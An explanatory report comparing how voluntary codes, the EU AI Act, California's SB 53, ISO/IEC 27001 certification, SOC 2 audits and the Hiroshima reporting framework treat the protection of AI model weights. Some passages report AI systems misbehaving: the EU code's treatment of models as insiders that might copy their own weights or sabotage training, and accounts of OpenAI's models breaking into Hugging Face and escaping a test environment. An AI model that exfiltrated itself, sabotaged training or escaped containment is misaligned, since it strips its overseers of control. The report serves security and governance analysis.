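The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published version 1.1 of its voluntary AI Controls Matrix in June 2026. The matrix has 18 domains, from auditing to managing staff devices, and separate guidelines for companies that develop models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommend an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes, which is more specific than the "planned intervals" of ISO/IEC 27001.

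Control AIS-04 of the matrix calls for a secure application development process but mentions weights only in the advice to auditors. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) ask auditors to verify that the developer signs weights and checkpoints, tracks their versions and validates them before deployment. These measures protect the integrity of the weights but do not stop a thief from copying them. Auditors also look for protection against model theft through APIs under another control, AIS-08.

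The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, is also voluntary. The government intended it as the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI adopted the resulting standard, EN 304 223, around the end of 2025. Both texts use "shall" for their main provisions, but these provisions bind only those who claim to follow them.

The UK code requires developers to put proportionate protections in place if their training data or model weights could be confidential, but leaves them to decide what is proportionate. According to the summary in AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), the code also requires developers to protect and monitor their AI assets, document their models, test security rigorously and dispose of data securely at the end of its life. Secure disposal matters for weights too, because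 a developer that retires a model may forget about its old checkpoints.

In the United States, NIST's publications are voluntary for private companies. Its clearest advice on weights is in SP 800-218A, a 2024 supplement to its guide to secure software development. The supplement recommends protecting weights from unauthorised access and modification, applying least privilege and storing weights separately from training data. For greater risks it also suggests measures such as encryption, digital signatures, multi-party authorisation and air-gapped environments, but it does not specify which models need which measures.

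NIST has since begun two broader projects. In August 2025 it proposed control overlays for AI, which adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to five situations, including the development of AI models. Its Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The overlays are likely to be more useful for protecting weights, because they can specify details that individual controls leave open, as the SL5 draft does. Neither project creates a legal duty for private developers.

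Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published its own voluntary guideline on 27 March 2026, after a month of public comment, according to the ministry's *Results of the public comment solicitation* (2026). The guideline, *AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026), is relevant to a Japanese company such as ABEJA, but it is mainly about attacks on running services. It concentrates on prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates a model with specially written input, and denial of service, in which an attacker overloads the system. The ministry chose these threats because an attacker can carry them out just by sending text to the model. It left out AI agents because the technology is changing too quickly.

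The main text does not mention stored weights. Its closest advice is to manage developers' access rights properly in the development environment and to keep audit logs. It also covers model extraction, which, like distillation, copies a model through its answers. To counter extraction, the ministry suggests limiting the rate of queries and withholding the probabilities of individual words. These measures make it harder to copy a model through the service, but they do not protect a weight file stored in a badly configured bucket.

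Following the guideline can have a legal benefit. Japanese law protects a trade secret only if it is useful, not publicly known, and managed as a secret by its owner. The ministry believes that secret data in an AI system can still meet the last condition after a leak if the system manages the data properly and has the recommended protections. This reasoning concerns data that users put into the system, but a developer suing someone for stealing its weights would also benefit from records of how it kept them secret.

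### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Roughly, a model has systemic risk if it is so capable that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. These providers must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

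The article doesn't mention model weights, but the recital that explains the duty does. This recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, mentions accidental leaks and model theft, and suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". The Hiroshima question that ABEJA answered contains almost the same list. A recital helps courts and regulators interpret a law but doesn't create a duty of its own.

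The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the example developer's model, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 6 × 10²³, which is about one-seventeenth of the threshold. Article 55 therefore does not apply to this developer unless the Commission designates the model, which it can do even below the threshold. By the same formula, a model with one trillion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the threshold.

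The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate models and order providers to correct problems, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not delay enforcement against model providers.

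The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their security practices in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

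It is less clear how well the Commission can check the answers. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should develop the capacity to verify them. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Companies that build products on a model can use another channel to complain about its provider's cybersecurity.

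### Who has to follow the EU's code of practice

Providers can rely on a code of practice to show that their protection is "adequate" until the EU has a harmonised standard, which is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to support the law. ETSI's EN 304 223, which grew out of the UK code, is not a harmonised standard.

Independent experts drafted the code, which appeared in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls it an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that covers weights. A provider that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 55 and convince the Commission that its own measures are adequate.

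The final text of that chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers the protection of weights in Commitment 6. Signatories first define a Security Goal, which names the attackers their measures are meant to stop. The goal must include insiders, non-state outside attackers and any other attackers the signatory expects. This resembles RAND's SL3, which covers crime syndicates and insiders, but the code does not set a level. It mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance against which signatories can compare their measures. A signatory that does not expect an attack by a foreign intelligence service can therefore leave that threat out of its goal, though it would have to defend that choice to the AI Office.

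The duty lasts until the provider publishes or securely deletes the weights. "Unreleased" weights therefore seem to include those of a model that customers already use through a paid service. A provider may introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable during training.

A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anybody can download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. But downloadable models often match the best private ones within months, so the exemption may soon cover a model that its provider still considers valuable. The code also doesn't specify how to compare two models when each is better at some tasks. A model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at finding security flaws should probably not be exempt.

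### The measures for unreleased weights

Appendix 4.2 of the code lists six measures for unreleased weights (the code's term is "parameters"). The example developer doesn't have to adopt these measures, but its systems illustrate what they would involve.

The organization would need a secure internal registry of every device and location where it stores weights. A single row for "final weights" in the asset register would not be enough. The location register described in an earlier section would be enough if it also covered checkpoints and compressed copies.

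The developer would also have to control access on every device that stores weights and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. If the company managed the three laptops with compressed copies, copying the weights to them would not have to trigger an alert. The code is less strict here than RAND's SL2 benchmark, which allows weights only on servers.

The text calls for encryption with at least 256-bit security in storage and transport, with the keys kept on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that protects keys on a particular computer. AES-256 provides this strength for stored files. Ordinary encrypted connections often fall short, even when they use AES-256 for the data, because the two computers typically agree on a key using a method that provides only about 128-bit security. On a strict reading, the developer would need a stronger key-agreement method whenever it moved weights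 between data centres.

The developer keeps its master key in a hardware security module rather than a TPM. The code allows such substitutions if they achieve the same objective and the provider justifies them in its Model Report, which it must give the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. This substitution would be easy to justify, since a hardware security module protects keys at least as well as a TPM.

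Programs may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. This rule would forbid unencrypted copies on the local disks of the 64 machines that serve the model. Loading the weights directly from the bucket into memory would comply.

The code also calls for confidential computing "as appropriate", using hardware that can attest to the software it runs. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so the loss of speed alone looks like a weak reason for a provider to avoid confidential computing. A provider would have a better argument if it ran its own data centre and had other protection against the people who operate the machines.

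The last of the six measures is to allow only staff who need physical access into data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and to inspect regularly for unauthorised people and devices. A developer that rents machines can't do this itself, so it has to require it in its contract with the cloud provider.

Appendix 4.3 adds four measures for people and programs that use the weights. The developer must explicitly authorise each person and program, enforce this with multifactor authentication and review the list at least every six months. The head of research already reviews access every three months, more often than required. A security team or an automated tool must review any software that can access the weights, and the developer must harden that software, for example by limiting how much it can output. The developer must also limit the number of people whose access bypasses these protections.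 The appendix sets no maximum, so a reduction from 135 to 13 would count, but a much smaller one might too.

The measures against insiders in Appendix 4.4 include background checks for employees and contractors who have, or might obtain, access to unreleased weights. Staff are also trained to recognise and report insider threats. The code treats AI models as possible insiders too, because a model might copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage another model's training. Providers therefore have to run models in sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, and check training data for signs of tampering.

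The provider also has to test whether its security measures work. Appendix 4.5 lists outside security reviews where the provider lacks expertise, frequent simulated attacks by a red team, and periodic tests of employees' integrity. A security team has to monitor alerts and respond to breaches. The outside reviews and simulated attacks are required only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", and the code doesn't specify how often they must take place.

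These lists omit two protections described in earlier sections: multi-party authorisation for copying weights and a maximum for the traffic leaving a data centre. The code does suggest limiting the output of programs that can access the weights. A provider could follow every listed measure and still let one engineer with the right permissions copy the whole file. But the provider's Security Goal covers insiders, so the AI Office could ask how the provider expects to stop that engineer.

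### Reporting a theft

If weights are stolen, a signatory to the code has five days to send the AI Office an initial report. Theft by an outsider appears to count, because the code's examples include the exfiltration of weights as well as self-exfiltration, in which the model copies itself. The wording fits ordinary theft awkwardly, though, since it refers to serious cybersecurity breaches to which the involvement of the provider's model "led". The provider has to report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved, even without proof of how the breach happened.

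Suppose a signatory discovers on 1 March that somebody has copied its weights. The initial report is due by 6 March and must cover, as far as the company knows, what happened, what harm resulted and how the company is responding. If the company sends that report on 6 March, an update is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report, with an analysis of the cause, is due by 19 June.

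The code doesn't specify when a theft of weights counts as resolved, since the thief may still have the file. If "resolved" means only that the attacker has lost access to the company's systems, the final report may come before anyone has misused the model.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Unlike Article 55, it mentions model weights explicitly. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties concerning weights apply only to those developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The example developer is far below both thresholds.

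A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer uses cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't list particular practices, so encryption, two-person approval and limits on outbound traffic are all optional.

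Once the developer has published its framework, it must follow it, and may face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague. A developer that promises "regular" access reviews has more leeway than one that promises monthly reviews, for which a missed review could be a violation. The law also lets developers remove details from the published version to protect trade secrets or security.

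Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers how Anthropic protects weights and responds to incidents, and the company uses it to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. Anthropic keeps it separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and sometimes goes further than the law.

California's rule on reporting thefts is narrower than the EU code's. A developer has to report unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, only if it results in death or bodily injury. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model, the developer would not have to tell California under this rule unless somebody was hurt or killed, and by then it might be hard to connect the harm to the stolen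 model.

### New York's RAISE Act and federal pre-emption

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it applies to developers of the largest models and requires them to publish a framework, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident. A company covered by both laws could use largely the same framework for each.

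In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for national legislation to override them. The order itself can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override one, and a court could block one that it found to conflict with federal law or the Constitution. In July 2026, Anthropic was still treating SB 53 as an obligation. A developer that follows the EU code would need to change little if the state laws disappeared, since the code is more specific about weights than either state law.

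### The same measures in different texts

The table compares five of these texts. "Not specified" means the text does not set out the measure, although a company might still adopt it to meet a more general requirement.

| | ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 | UK code | Japanese guideline | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Binding on large developers |
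| Names weights | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inventory | List of information and its owners | List of AI assets | Not specified | Every device and location that stores weights | Not specified |
| Encryption | Company sets its own rules | Proportionate protection | Not specified | At least 256-bit security; keys on a TPM | Not specified |
| Multi-factor login | Advised for critical systems | Not specified | Not specified | Required for access to weights | Not specified |
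| Access review | Regular | Evaluate access controls | Manage developers' rights | At least every six months | Not specified |
| Insider programme | Background checks and training | Staff training | Not specified | Background checks, training and integrity tests | Framework has to cover insiders |
| Security testing | Company sets the extent | Before release | Simulated attacks advised | Outside reviews and simulated attacks, as appropriate | Not specified |
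| Incident report to authorities | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline | Not specified | Five days | 15 days, if the theft causes injury or death |

The wording of an encryption requirement can matter a lot. For example, a large developer might store its weights in Amazon S3 and rely on the default encryption, which uses a key that Amazon manages.

Under SB 53, the provider's default encryption could be enough if the developer promises nothing more in its framework. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "adequate" protection, so whether the default is enough depends on what the Commission would accept for that model. The UK code calls for "proportionate" protection and leaves the developer to judge what that means. ISO/IEC 27001 is a little more specific because it requires the developer to write and follow rules for the use of cryptography, but those rules may allow the provider's default.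 NIST's SP 800-218A lists encryption as a possible measure for protecting weights but doesn't specify its strength or who should hold the key.

Only the EU code is specific enough to reveal gaps in this arrangement, because it requires more than a statement that the weights are encrypted. The developer would have to show that the key is stored in a TPM or somewhere equally secure, that weights in transit have 256-bit security, and that programs decrypt them only into temporary memory.

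The developer would still rely on other parts of the code to protect against a thief with a stolen login. These are multifactor authentication, the six-monthly check of who has access, and the limit on how many people can bypass the hardened software.

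## What a certificate or an audit shows

A developer can follow ISO/IEC 27001 without having anyone else check its work. In its Hiroshima report, ABEJA describes its security as "ISMS-compliant" but does not mention a certificate. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of small and medium-sized Danish companies, quotes a participant whose company had passed a compliance check but considered certification too expensive. The participant also feared that people would think less of a company that gained a certificate and later gave it up.

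Certification adds an outside auditor's judgement. How much a customer can learn from it about the safety of model weights depends on which systems the auditor examined and how.

### From application to certificate

ISO publishes the standard but does not certify organisations. Certifiers do that, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. ISMS-AC (2026), which accredits certifiers in Japan, explains that ISO/IEC 17011 applies to accreditation bodies, ISO/IEC 27006-1 to certifiers and ISO/IEC 27001 to organisations seeking a certificate. AWS's ISO page, for example, names EY CertifyPoint as AWS's certifier and the Dutch Accreditation Council as EY CertifyPoint's accreditation body.

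To be certified, the example developer first needs a working ISMS, with records of an internal audit and a management review. In stage 1, according to IBM, the certifier confirms that key documents exist and are complete, including the security policy, the Statement of Applicability and the risk treatment plan. In stage 2, auditors interview staff, watch them work and examine records to test whether the developer does what its documents describe.

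The auditors can't examine every record, so they take samples. The developer's 50 researchers make about 100 requests a year to run jobs on the final weights. If some of these went through without approval, the chance that a random sample includes at least one of them is:

| Unapproved requests among the 100 | Auditor checks 10 | Auditor checks 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 42% | 77% |
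| 20 | 90% | More than 99% |

Audit sampling is good at detecting rules that staff routinely ignore, but it is likely to miss a single exception, which may be enough for a thief to steal model weights.

When the developer fails to meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity. They would probably classify it as major if nobody had reviewed access to the weights for a year, because that would cast doubt on whether the ISMS works. The certifier would then have to verify that the developer had corrected the problem before issuing a certificate. A single review done three weeks late would probably be minor, and a credible plan to prevent another late review would be enough.

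An ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years. Salesforce's *ISO 27001* describes the usual cycle as a yearly surveillance audit and a renewal audit at the end. Surveillance audits examine only part of the management system, so auditors may not look at a particular control again until renewal. By then an AI developer may have replaced both its models and the machines that run them.

### SOC 2 reports and penetration tests

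Customers in the United States often ask for a SOC 2 report instead. An accounting firm writes it under the rules of the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. The company describes its system and controls, and the auditor judges them against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. For a Type I report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also assesses whether the controls worked over a period of months, and lists the tests and any failures found.

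According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest Type II report runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and covers every category except processing integrity. The period ended just before OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July 2026, so the report does not assess the company's controls during that incident. The test environment may also have been outside the report's scope.

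In a penetration test, the developer hires specialists to break into its systems and report how they did it. The three methods would apply differently to the case of the former contractor described earlier, who could still read the checkpoints after leaving in March.

| | ISO/IEC 27001 audit | SOC 2 Type II audit | Penetration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the organisation run an ISMS that meets the standard? | Did the controls it describes work throughout the period? | Can these testers break in? |
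| The contractor's account | Auditors check the procedure for leavers and a sample of cases | Auditors sample leavers from the whole period and report accounts that stayed open | Testers may find the account and use it to reach the checkpoints |
| What the customer receives | A certificate | A detailed report, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Often only a summary |
| What it can easily miss | Controls that work as planned but are too weak | Systems that the company left out of its description | Routes that the testers had no time or permission to try |

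Penetration tests provide the most direct evidence of how strong the defences are, but the result depends on the testers. A team that has two weeks and is not allowed to bribe staff poorly simulates an attack by a crime syndicate, let alone one by an intelligence service. A clean result also becomes outdated as soon as the developer changes its systems.

### Reading a certificate

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate contains little information about individual controls, but its details matter. Bureau Veritas (2026) issued a seven-page certificate to IBM's cloud infrastructure business in August 2026.

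| Part | IBM's certificate | What a customer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | IBM Cloud Infrastructure (IaaS), Dallas | Whether this is the company or unit that will hold its data |
| Scope | Design, development and support of an infrastructure management system and cloud services, with 13 options listed | Whether the list includes the service it will use |
| Locations | Headquarters and 46 numbered sites | Whether its data will stay at these sites |
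| Statement of Applicability | Version 1.34, dated 4/3/2026 | Whether any copy it receives is the same version |
| Dates | First certified in October 2014; expires on 1 October 2029 | Whether the certificate is still valid |

The certificate gives the Dallas headquarters the full scope but lists only "Datacenter Operations" for the numbered sites. A team writing software at one of those sites would apparently be outside the certified activities there.

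The version number helps only customers who can get the Statement of Applicability. IBM treats its Statement as confidential, while Salesforce lists its Statements next to its certificates and OpenAI's portal lists one. If a developer's Statement excludes A.8.12, the control on preventing data leakage, a customer should examine the stated reason before trusting the developer with anything valuable.

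### A service scope and a research scope

The example developer could apply for a certificate that covers only the service it sells, or one that also covers the research cluster where it trains its models. The table uses the developer's staff numbers from the section on access rights.

| | Service scope | Research scope |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Provision of a language model service to customers | Development, training, evaluation and provision of language models |
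| Weights on the serving machines | Included | Included |
| Checkpoints on the research cluster | Left out | Included |
| Training data | Left out | Included |
| Staff whose work auditors may examine | 62 | 137 |
| People who can take part in copying the final weights | 6 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

The service scope includes the serving and product engineers, storage administrators and security staff, but leaves out the seven people who request or approve copies of the weights. Auditors could still ask how the service checks the weights it receives, but they would have no reason to check who can read the checkpoints. The developer could advertise itself as "ISO 27001 certified" in either case.

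Companies have reason to choose the service scope, since their customers mostly want to know whether their own data are safe, and those data are in the service. People worried about the theft of a dangerous model also need evidence about the research systems.

OpenAI makes its certificate publicly available and describes it as covering its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has a longer list that includes Codex, its coding assistant, but neither description mentions research clusters. Auditors may still have examined some protections for weights, since the service can't run without the weights, but the product names don't show whether anyone checked the checkpoints. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* similarly describes Anthropic's SOC 2 Type II assessment as covering the "production environment", where Claude answers customers.

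Other organisations have chosen scopes closer to development. The Japanese company AI inside has a certificate for the "design, development and provision of AI platforms and engines", according to its *Information Security Policy*. This probably includes at least some training, though the wording isn't explicit. AIST's *Information Security Policy* (2022) gives the scope for ABCI, a Japanese computing cluster for AI, as the operation and maintenance of "cloud computing systems for artificial intelligence processing" at three sites. That scope includes the machines on which people train models, but it covers only the operator's work, so a company that rents time on ABCI still has to protect its own accounts and files.

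A certificate's scope can also have legal consequences. In South Korea, regulators can reduce a company's fine for a privacy violation if it holds ISMS-P, a national certificate for information security and personal data protection. Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* reports that the phone company SK Telecom did not qualify because its certificate covered only customer services such as its T World site. The online retailer Coupang had a certificate for all its services and still suffered a breach that affected 33.7 million customers.

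### Whether certified organisations have fewer incidents

There is little evidence that certification reduces breaches. Matteo Podrecca's doctoral thesis *ISO/IEC 27001* (2023) reviews about 15 years of research on the standard and finds only three papers that focus explicitly on its effects. Two examine share prices and the third is theoretical, so none counts incidents.

Asia Business Daily reported in December 2025 that 27 of South Korea's 263 ISMS-P certified companies, about 10%, had experienced data breaches. Certification therefore doesn't prevent every breach, but the report can't show whether it helps because it gives no rate for similar uncertified companies. Pandey's thesis compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches. Such a sample can suggest which controls failed, but not how often organisations in either group avoid a breach. Mirtsch et al. (2021)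 surveyed 125 German companies about the effects they had experienced, but all were certified, so the survey has no uncertified group for comparison.

Even a study with a proper comparison group would face the problem that careful companies are more likely to seek certification. Suppose that 5% of careful companies and 15% of careless ones suffer a breach each year, and that a certificate makes no difference. If 80% of certified companies are careful but only 30% of uncertified ones are, then:

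certified: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%

uncertified: 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 15% = 12%

Certified companies could have about 40% fewer breaches without certification causing any of the difference. The comparison can also understate any benefit of certification, for example if companies seek it after a breach or because they are attractive targets.

The most detailed research concerns money. Podrecca, Culot and colleagues (2022), in *Information security and value creation*, studied the financial results of 143 US-listed companies that gained certification between 2005 and 2018. They matched each one with an average of about seven uncertified companies of similar size and earlier performance, from the same industry where possible. They then calculated:

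abnormal change = change at the certified company − median change at the matched companies

If a certified company's return on assets rose from 5% to 8% while the median for its matches rose from 5% to 6%, the abnormal change was 2 percentage points. From two years before the certification year to two years after, the median abnormal change was 1.55 percentage points for return on assets, about $8,300 for operating income per employee and 4.89 percentage points for annual sales growth. All three were statistically significant.

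The team found no significant difference in the year before this period began, which makes it less likely that the certified companies were already pulling ahead. But matching by size and past results can't account for better management or a plan to enter new markets. Most of the improvement in sales growth came in the year before certification, when customers couldn't yet have been responding to the certificate, although the preparations may have helped. Companies with a larger share of foreign sales gained more in profitability, which fits the idea that certificates reassure distant customers. Companies in high-tech industries gained no more than others.

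Investors also seem to value certification. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* (Deane et al., 2019) examined 111 announcements and found that they had a positive and statistically significant effect on share prices. Investors might expect certified companies to have fewer breaches, but they might equally expect them to make more sales.

None of these studies examines AI developers as a group or measures thefts of model weights. Because there are no confirmed public thefts to count, a study of AI developers would have to use other outcomes, such as how many unregistered copies auditors find or how far penetration testers get.

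### Arguments over certification

The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Tokyo CyberSecurity HandBook 2025* (2025) warns that companies preparing for an audit often start with good intentions and end up writing documents for their own sake. It advises them to describe what staff actually do instead of what they ought to do. Stage 2 auditors are supposed to notice when documents don't match practice, but South Korea's government concluded that its own certification scheme relied too heavily on documents. Under a reform announced in April 2026, assessors will watch live demonstrations, look for vulnerabilities and carry out penetration tests, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The government aims to fully implement the tougher standards in 2027.

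Another objection is that the developer chooses how much risk to accept. An auditor can question a likelihood score that ignores well-known attacks, but can't refuse a certificate just because a competitor protects its weights better. A customer can partly solve this by writing a fixed requirement into the contract, such as protection at RAND's SL3. The ISMS then has to address that requirement, and auditors can check whether it does.

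Certifiers acknowledge the limits of their work. In its *Certificate of Registration* for the telecommunications company Lumen, Schellman warns that its audits are "not designed to detect or prevent criminal activity" that may lead to a breach. EY CertifyPoint's certificate for AWS cites the limits of sampling and disclaims any assurance about the company's performance. For weights, auditors could reduce this sampling problem by choosing records according to risk. The example developer rarely copies its final weights, so auditors could examine every approved copy and sample only the routine jobs.

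The developer also pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. Schellman's *ISO business policy* says the company follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, and that its staff are independent of clients. Accreditation bodies can act against a certifier that breaks the rules. Withdrawing a certificate may still be rare. By December 2025, South Korea had never revoked an ISMS-P certificate, even after the breaches at 27 certified companies.

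The best argument for certification is that it makes a company do dull but important work. The company must assign an owner to each risk and review access on time, and an outside auditor returns every year to check what it did about the previous year's findings. A developer could do this work without a certificate, but without the auditor's visit it could easily postpone the access review until after the next model release.

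Certification also saves customers work. If 300 business customers each wanted to inspect the developer's access controls, the developer would have to refuse most of them, but one audit can give them all some evidence. Customers still have to take much on trust. A participant in *No Silver Bullet* accepted that a SOC 2-audited supplier claimed to write secure code, but added that "you have to trust that they actually do it".

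A certificate is reasonable evidence that a company has a process for finding and correcting routine failures in the certified part of its business. It is weak evidence that the company could stop a capable thief, because auditors don't have to test that.

### Assurance designed for AI

Companies can also get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, through a similar audit. Anthropic publishes its certificate on its Trust Center. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes an ISO/IEC 42001 system that covers its consumer and business AI products and models, a wider scope than its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has. The gap in evidence about research clusters remains, because ISO/IEC 42001 has no specific requirements for storing weights.

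OpenAI also mentions an evaluation by the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry. The entry is at Level 1, which means the company assessed itself, as a badge on OpenAI's page also indicates. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024), OpenAI used a general questionnaire on cloud security.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines for model providers, auditors should obtain any existing SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports and confirm that they cover training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. Auditors should also check that the yearly independent assessments include important changes, such as a new model architecture. An auditor who followed these guidelines would notice if the example developer's certificate covered only its service.

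Under the guidelines, auditors should also check that the list of models is complete before sampling from it. They compare the developer's model registry with the logs of its training jobs and deployment systems. If the registry lists 40 models but the logs show 46 completed training runs, the auditors can ask what happened to the other six. Without this comparison, the sample could never include an unregistered model.

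The auditors could still miss a compressed copy on a laptop, because making one requires no training run. To find it, they would have to search the developer's devices or examine the results of the developer's own search for large files.

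## What AI companies report doing

A certificate may cover only the service a company sells, so outsiders who want to know how the company protects unreleased weights have to rely largely on its own descriptions. The Hiroshima reporting framework collects such descriptions from many companies through a common set of questions. It opened on 7 February 2025, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 countries began under Japan's presidency in 2023. Companies use it to show how they apply the HAIP code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

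### From free text to tick-boxes

Version 1.0 of the questionnaire had one five-part question on AI-specific information security. Companies had to explain how they assess cybersecurity risks, protect their most valuable trade secrets and handle vulnerabilities. They also had to say how often they review their security measures and whether they have a programme to detect insider threats. The part on trade secrets mentioned limiting access to unreleased model weights as an example, and also covered the secure storage of algorithms and datasets.

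Companies could make their HAIP reports as long or as short as they liked. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 pages for ABEJA, 18 for Hitachi and 23 for Amazon. OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the form takes three to four hours. That is enough time to summarise existing policies, but probably not to gather new evidence, such as how many people can copy the weights.

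According to Brookings' summary of *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, the framework has had documented success, but companies' reports are hard to compare and its purpose and audience are unclear. If one company describes its encryption and another describes its staff training, a reader can't tell whether the first also trains its staff or the second also uses encryption.

Version 2.0 replaced much of the free text with tick-boxes on 28 May 2026, to attract a wider range of organisations, including smaller companies, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Only 25 organisations had taken part by the start of May, but 57 said they would join the new version. At the end of November 2026, OECD's *Browse Reports* listed 35 second-round reports, 31 of them published on 2 October, so at least 22 of the 57 had no second-round report listed. ABEJA and the Japanese AI company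 Preferred Networks had reported in the first round but not the second, and Meta and xAI had reported in neither.

### The security items in version 2.0

Question 11 of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* covers cybersecurity. Parts A to D are checkboxes, which the table paraphrases. Part E is a text field where companies describe their main measures and indicate which are specific to particularly sensitive AI assets.

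| Part | Measures a company can tick |
|---|---|
| 11.A: governance, policy and assessments | Assess AI-specific risks; model threats such as data poisoning; align policies with standards such as ISO/IEC 27001; manage vulnerabilities; plan for incidents; train staff; include AI in wider security risk management; review measures regularly |
| 11.B: technical and operational controls | Use multifactor authentication and role-based access; encrypt datasets and models; restrict physical access; monitor activity and log access; develop or deploy AI securely; test for AI-specific risks |
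| 11.C: sensitive or high-value assets | Limit access by role or need to know; store weights, datasets and algorithms in secure, access-controlled environments; use hardware security modules or confidential computing where feasible; log access; require confidentiality agreements |
| 11.D: insider risk | Screen or vet staff; monitor for unauthorised access; train staff; have procedures for escalating insider risks |

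These 23 measures make it easier to compare companies, and a small company can use them to check for things it may have overlooked. But each box records only whether a company has a measure, and most of the boxes don't specify how strong the measure is.

The example developer could have ticked all five boxes in 11.C before it reformed its access rules, assuming it already logged access and had staff sign confidentiality agreements. It limited access to the weights by role, although the permitted roles included all 125 research and engineering staff. It stored the weights in an access-controlled area and kept its signing keys in a hardware security module. After the reforms it would tick the same five boxes, even though the number of people who could copy the final weights on their own had fallen from 135 to zero.

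The tick boxes in question 11 don't cover multi-party authorisation, egress limits, the number of stored copies or the strongest attacker the company expects to stop. A company can add any of this in 11.E, but if it doesn't, its ticked boxes will look much the same whether or not it has considered these points.

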